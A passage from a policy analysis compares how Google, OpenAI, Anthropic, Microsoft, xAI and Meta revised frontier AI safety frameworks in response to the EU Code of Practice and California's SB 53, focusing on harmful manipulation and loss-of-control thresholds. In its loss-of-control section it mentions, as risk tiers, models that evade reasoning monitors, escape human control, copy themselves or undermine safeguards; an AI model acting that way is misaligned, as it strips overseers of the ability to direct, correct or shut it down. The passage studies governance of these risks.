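The same dating applies to the verbs "direct", "modify" and "shut down" in Google's announcement. The first two drafts describe loss of control but don't mention the ability to do any of these to a model.

The third draft may also have influenced one of Google's thresholds. It gives examples of when a model could pose significant risks during development, including when AI does the work of "capability research teams at a top AI company for similar total costs". Google's new wording of its automation CCL in version 3.0 is closer to this example, both in referring to a team and in how it compares costs. Google may have taken the idea from the draft, or someone at Google may have suggested it to the drafters. If the draft was the source, the Code influenced a technical threshold as well as Google's procedures.

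Company practice also does not explain why Google added acceptance criteria when it did. Google had promised in Seoul to develop and deploy models only if the remaining risks stayed below its thresholds, but it wrote no general rule for accepting risk until it had agreed to the Code.

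## What OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers did under the same rules

If the law caused a change in Google's framework, other developers under the same law should have made similar changes around the same time. According to METR, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the maker of Grok, also signed the Code's safety chapter. SB 53 covers any large developer of frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic also wrote separate documents for regulators, which show what a developer writes when it is openly trying to meet the law's requirements.

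### OpenAI drops persuasion, then adds manipulation

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk in the first version of its voluntary safety policy but removed it from the second, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April of that year. To be tracked, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit these criteria and also left it off its list of risks needing more research. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

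Google reasoned similarly five months later, when it said that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly. But Google used this to justify a low level of security, while OpenAI had left the risk out. The EU finished the Code between the two decisions. In April, OpenAI may have expected little pressure from Europe on this subject. Fortune (2025) reported that the latest draft of the Code had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary, which worried some members of the European Parliament.

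OpenAI brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026. This document is OpenAI's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the Code. It covers all four of the Code's specified risks. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation partly as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", an unusual phrase from the Code that Google had avoided.

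OpenAI set three tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It argued that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. The Code requires a tier for manipulation, so OpenAI's public text is further from the Code on this point than Google's, although OpenAI may have given the AI Office more than it published.

OpenAI called its approach to manipulation "exploratory due to its nascency" and warned that it might change substantially. Google had hedged its manipulation CCL in almost the same terms eight months earlier. OpenAI's staff had probably read Google's framework, so the two companies' choices are not fully independent.

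### Loss of control and the Code's phrases

OpenAI drew on both laws to define loss of control. It began with the Code's "direct, modify, or shut down", then added California's language about evading control and about crimes that a model commits on its own.

OpenAI's highest tier describes a model so stealthy that monitoring its reasoning cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. Google had dropped a similar level, its second for instrumental reasoning, from its own framework a month earlier. In 2025, OpenAI had treated models that undermine safeguards or copy themselves only as research topics, without thresholds. The law seems to have led OpenAI to publish tiers that it had considered premature, and OpenAI still calls most of them exploratory. Google had written its levels before the Code was final.

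OpenAI's new document also helps to explain the phrases that Google added to version 3.0. It uses "acceptance determination", "model-independent information" and a "justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", none of which is in the main text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI says it designed the new document to meet legal requirements, so these phrases clearly come from those requirements. This is further evidence that the phrases Google added were not ordinary industry language.

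OpenAI published no forecasts of dangerous capabilities, even in a document written for the Code. This makes Google's failure to publish forecasts weaker evidence that it wasn't following the Code closely.

In other respects OpenAI followed the two laws more closely than Google did. Unlike Google in version 3.0, OpenAI describes how staff detect, investigate and report safety incidents, names the subsidiary responsible for compliance in each jurisdiction, and promises to publish the reasons for material updates within 30 days.

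### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. In its announcement, Anthropic said the new framework covered cyber attacks, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, but did not mention manipulation, which SB 53 does not cover.

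By 23 July 2026, ten days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Anthropic (2026) was describing the same framework as also covering harmful manipulation. Anthropic may have added that coverage months earlier, or the first description may have been incomplete. But the order is what one would expect if Anthropic wrote first for California and then for Europe.

Anthropic did not add manipulation to the thresholds in its voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The July 2026 version sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic had narrowed the policy in February by removing radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, as Williams and Freund of GovAI reported in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

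Comparing the two documents shows that the one for regulators covers cyber attacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and manipulation, while Anthropic's own policy does not. Anthropic says it also studies cybersecurity and election integrity outside the policy.

### Microsoft, xAI and Meta

Microsoft is the best comparison for Google because it also kept a single document. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) updates a February 2025 version "following finalization of" the Code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a similar state law, according to its change log. The first listed change adds the risks of harmful manipulation and loss of control.

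Microsoft's definitions follow the Code too. Microsoft defines manipulation as the ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale", and says loss of control involves a model that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down. It set no thresholds for either risk and said it was still researching how to test for them.

xAI and Meta published frameworks soon after the final Code, on 20 August and 14 July 2025 respectively, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Only xAI had signed the Code. Yet xAI's policy still did not list manipulation in METR's December comparison, so signing the Code had not led the company to include it.

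| Developer | Documents | Harmful manipulation | Link to the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | One | CCL added September 2025 | None stated |
| Microsoft | One | Added February 2026, no threshold | Stated in the change log |
| OpenAI | Two | Persuasion dropped April 2025; manipulation in the compliance document May 2026, no tiers | Written for the law |
| Anthropic | Two | In the compliance framework by July 2026; no threshold in the voluntary policy | Written for the law |

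Google was the first to cover manipulation, five months before Microsoft and eight before OpenAI. If the Code alone had determined the timing, its signatories would have moved together in the summer of 2025. The law best explains why all four companies came to cover manipulation, especially OpenAI, which had recently decided that the risk did not belong in its policy. Google's research best explains why it moved early and could define a threshold when Microsoft and OpenAI did not.

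Four companies are a small sample, and they may have received different legal advice. xAI's lawyers, for example, may have decided that it was enough to cover manipulation in documents for the AI Office. The companies also faced different deadlines under the Code.

OpenAI and Microsoft both adopted the Code's language about strategic distortion but wrote no test for it. Google wrote a test in its own words, drawing on its researchers' work.

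### Changes that did not need the law

Comparison with other developers suggests that some of Google's other changes did not come from the law. In April 2025, OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with high cyber capability. Google used almost the same phrase in September, when it extended its safety case reviews to internal use, though it applied the rule to AI research. OpenAI had published its version almost three months before California's bill mentioned internal use, so Google's wording more likely came from a competitor's policy than from either law.

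OpenAI had also written in its policy, before the Code was final, that AI self-improvement could create "new challenges for human control of AI systems". Google made the same connection in version 3.0 and could have found it there.

Like Google, OpenAI is willing to consider rivals' weaker safeguards. It said in April 2025 that it might lower its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. But it attached conditions that Google did not: OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

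Anthropic's policy had a similar escape clause. In February 2026 the company went further and dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, arguing that any developer pausing alone would fall behind less careful ones. Williams and Freund were particularly concerned about this change, though they thought being honest about such limits was better than retaining a promise the company would not keep.

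Competition explains these clauses better than regulation does, and it may also explain why Google removed its own language about pausing. Google might instead have feared that regulators would enforce a promise to pause, but legal exposure evidently does not force a company to drop such a promise. Microsoft revised its document to fit three sets of rules and still promises in it to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

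### One document or two

Anthropic and OpenAI gave similar reasons for separating their voluntary policies from their legal ones. Anthropic wanted its policy to reflect what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law, and did not want to expand it "to address every obligation we face". Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" to mean something like an existential threat, which is far more serious than the harm California's threshold requires. When OpenAI (2026) announced its compliance document, it called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

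OpenAI's voluntary policy concerns harm to thousands of people, while its compliance document uses California's figure of more than 50 deaths. A company that put both thresholds in one document would have to explain which applied to which rule.

Keeping a promise out of the compliance document may also make it harder to enforce, an advantage that neither company mentioned. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it will halt development of a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. The highest cyber and CBRN tiers in its compliance document describe nearly the same capabilities, but there OpenAI does not expressly promise to halt development. It says only that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. OpenAI may have just wanted to avoid repetition, but this leaves one of its strongest commitments out of the text that California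 is most likely to enforce.

The GovAI team member who reviewed version 3.1 did not think a separate legal document was necessary, and tentatively welcomed Google's decision not to write one (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). A single document helps the public because regulators can check the same rules that the company presents as its own. With two, a company can weaken its voluntary policy without changing its legal document, and outsiders have to read both to understand what it has promised.

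It is easier to tell why a company wrote something when it keeps its compliance document separate. OpenAI, for example, covers manipulation only in its compliance document, so the reason is fairly obviously regulation. Google combined its research and its responses to regulation in one text without marking which was which, so outsiders have to infer its motives from dates and matching phrases. Google could have avoided this in a few lines. Microsoft also has a single document, but its change log names the laws and lists what the company changed after them.

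### Updates as the deadlines approached

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated fuller frameworks as US and EU compliance deadlines approached. Meta's inclusion is consistent with the law having prompted these changes, because the AI Act and SB 53 bind Meta even though it did not sign the Code.

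The timing is weaker evidence than it looks that the law prompted an update, because developers revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026, though it does not use that policy as its main response to regulation. An update shortly before a deadline is stronger evidence when the company names the law, as OpenAI and Microsoft did, or when the new text contains the law's phrases, as Google's did.

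The institute also concluded that the frameworks had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits, or clear authority over decisions. Google's undefined "severe scale" and unnamed governance bodies are examples of this wider problem, so they are poor evidence that Google in particular was resisting the law.
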